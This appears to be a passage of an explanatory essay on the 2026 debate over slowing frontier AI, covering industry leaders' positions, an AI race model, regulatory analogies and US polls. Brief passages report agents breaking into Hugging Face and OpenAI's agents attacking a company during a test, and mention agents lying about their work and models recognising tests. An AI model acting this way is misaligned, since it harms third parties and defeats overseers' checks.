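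Some of the pressure came from employees. Days before the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, his post drew more than 100 million views, and two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

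The day the essay came out, Sam Altman said he agreed and promised evaluators the access that OpenAI later struggled to deliver. The next day he wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or a competition waiver before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace.

It is less clear whether they agreed on how much to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes a post in which Altman wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." He expected progress to stay rapid but be slower than it could be, because safety cases and monitoring are costly. By that definition, any company that spends a significant amount on safety is already pacing itself. Gene Munster, an investor, compared the likely slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200.

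Amodei returned to the subject in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful ones can make it very small. As I read them, Amodei thinks readiness is mostly a matter of doing known things well, while Zvi doubts that the known things are enough.

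### Whether customers will keep AI safe

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, rejected an industry-wide slowdown. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Huang as saying that companies should pause if their product isn't safe, but otherwise "run as fast as they can". In Huang's view, each company can judge the readiness of its own products, one at a time.

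Zuckerberg expected companies to answer honestly because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, which gives developers a commercial reason to make their models behave. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same.

This argument is good for faults that customers notice. If an agent lies about its work or deletes the wrong files, people will stop paying for it, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits that pattern. The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else. Hugging Face was not the customer of the agents that broke into its systems, and a criminal who wants help with an attack would prefer a model with fewer safeguards. Zuckerberg also pointed to developers' liability for harm, but developers rarely have to pay for all of it.

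Musk proposed letting competitors test each other's models before release. Rivals have expertise that outside assessors find hard to hire, and they would be unlikely to be lenient. But a rival gains from delaying a release, so someone else would still have to judge whether its objections were sound.

### Whether to trust the people asking

Many of Amodei's critics questioned his motives more than his evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to "police and regulate itself". Anthropic was ahead in the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Michael Burry called the proposals self-serving. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI that if their unreleased models were dangerous,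 they could simply stop building them.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would crush new companies that can't afford to comply. This objection applies less to Anthropic's June proposal. As The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains, the proposal would cover only developers of very large models that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The objection applies more to the September plan, because the leading companies would negotiate the speed limit among themselves. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed such limits. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

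A company can benefit from a warning that is also true, so suspicion of its motives is a good reason to want outside evidence but can't replace it. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up is more useful here than anything Amodei could say about himself.

### Whether a rival will get there first

President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins," and called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. On this view, delay is dangerous, so a model is ready once it can compete.

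Trump said that a slowdown would help China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the same proposal an attempt to hold China back. Each side assumed that the other would gain from a slowdown. This is a poor start for negotiations, but it also suggests that neither side had worked out who would benefit.

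The New Indian Express describes a model of an AI race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players each choose whether to pause or race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and how sure they are that there is a prize. Both may pause, or both may race. In other cases, both would like to pause but each fears the other won't, or the leader pauses while the other player races to catch up.

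Amodei's plan to slow down at home while restricting China's access to chips seems to assume that last case. In the model, though, that case ends when the player behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Trump's remark amounts to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. He also leaves out the harm from losing control, so he doesn't say what a country would have won if it couldn't control the system it had built.

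An agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Amodei cites the SALT talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

### Comparisons with other industries

In June, Amodei grouped cars, aircraft and drugs together as comparisons for frontier AI, but the United States regulates them differently. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect, while aircraft and new drugs need approval first. Regulating AI like cars would be fairly close to the present arrangement, while regulating it like aircraft would require approval before deployment.

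An aircraft manufacturer has to show the regulator that a design meets detailed written standards before an airline can carry passengers in it. Much of the knowledge behind those standards came from investigations of past crashes, and AI has no comparable standards for a regulator to apply. A test flight endangers few people besides the crew, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test.

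An opinion piece in Financial Express compares AI evaluation to a hypothetical drug trial in which the company funds the work, selects the investigators, decides which findings to publish and then calls the process independent. But drug companies routinely fund trials of their own products and choose the investigators. Patients are protected because the company must show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, and a regulator can examine the data and refuse approval. The comparison is therefore a better argument for giving someone that power over AI than for changing who pays. It fails in other ways, because a drug has a fixed composition and a few stated uses, while a general-purpose model has countless uses, can be changed overnight by its developer and, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested.

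Anthropic compares METR to bank examiners. A bank has to satisfy its supervisor that it has enough capital and sound controls. Examiners' reports on American banks are normally confidential, which is tolerable because the supervisor can order changes. METR can't order changes, so its influence depends on what it publishes, and a redaction matters more than it would in banking. Banks also have capital to absorb losses that nobody predicted, while AI developers have no equivalent for an unexpected failure.

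The White House Accord borrows the idea of an outside auditor from financial accounting. Managers prepare a company's accounts, and the auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether they contain serious misstatements. That opinion doesn't cover whether the business will survive, and companies with honest accounts often go bankrupt. A clean audit under Illinois's law would have a similar limit. AI developers also lack shared rules like those accountants use to define profit, so each developer decides for itself what risk is acceptable.

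### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters asked about AI in several national surveys in the weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The Straits Times carried Reuters/Ipsos results, the Los Angeles Times reported on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and Quinnipiac University Poll published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last two figures for Quinnipiac's question on pace come from *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Elbalad News's Arabic report on the same poll.

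| Poll of US adults | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, online, 1,277 people, ended 20 September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | Which matters more, developing AI safely and responsibly or staying ahead of the world? | Safely 73%, ahead 23% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
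| Quinnipiac, same poll | What should US companies do about the pace? | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, speed up 5% |
| AP-NORC, reported 8 October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Support for slowing down or stopping is 55% in one poll and 77% in another, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, and about a third of people took neither side. Quinnipiac offered four courses of action, two of them cautious, and gave safety evaluation as the reason for caution.

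Poll questions about competition with China show the effect more clearly. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important for the government. In Quinnipiac's, 69% called it important. The two results may not conflict if Quinnipiac counted "somewhat important" answers, as it did in its question about guardrails. Quinnipiac also found that 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation. At least half of the respondents must therefore have put safety first and also called competition with China important (81 + 69 − 100 = 50). A poll that makes people choose between the two can hide how many want both.

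The 86% figure comes closest to measuring public support for testing, but the only drawback included in the question was slower development. Support would probably have been lower if the question had also included higher prices or a Chinese lead. The question also didn't specify who would set and check the standards, and the polls provide only partial guidance on that. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting standards, and 74% in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But 67% in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

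Small changes between polls also call for caution. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since March. With samples of about this size, a three-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March despite the summer's incidents.

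### Whether opinion has changed laws or sales

Public support for requirements on AI companies has had little visible effect on federal law. Trump signed a voluntary accord with the companies the day before Quinnipiac published its finding that 86% wanted to require them to meet independent standards, and he has praised their self-policing. The House of Representatives was in recess until November. Voters who care about AI may also not know whom to reward, since few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling it. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws on frontier developers before the autumn polls, so those polls can't explain the laws.

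Buyers seem even less affected. By September, Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row, according to Karpf, although most Americans distrust people in Amodei's position. A company can do very well with the minority who trust it, or with customers who dislike its leaders but find the product useful. Still, these facts are awkward for Zuckerberg, whose argument depends on customers acting on their doubts. When CNBC asked Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, whether the slowdown debate had changed his long-term outlook for AI chips, he said "not in the least".
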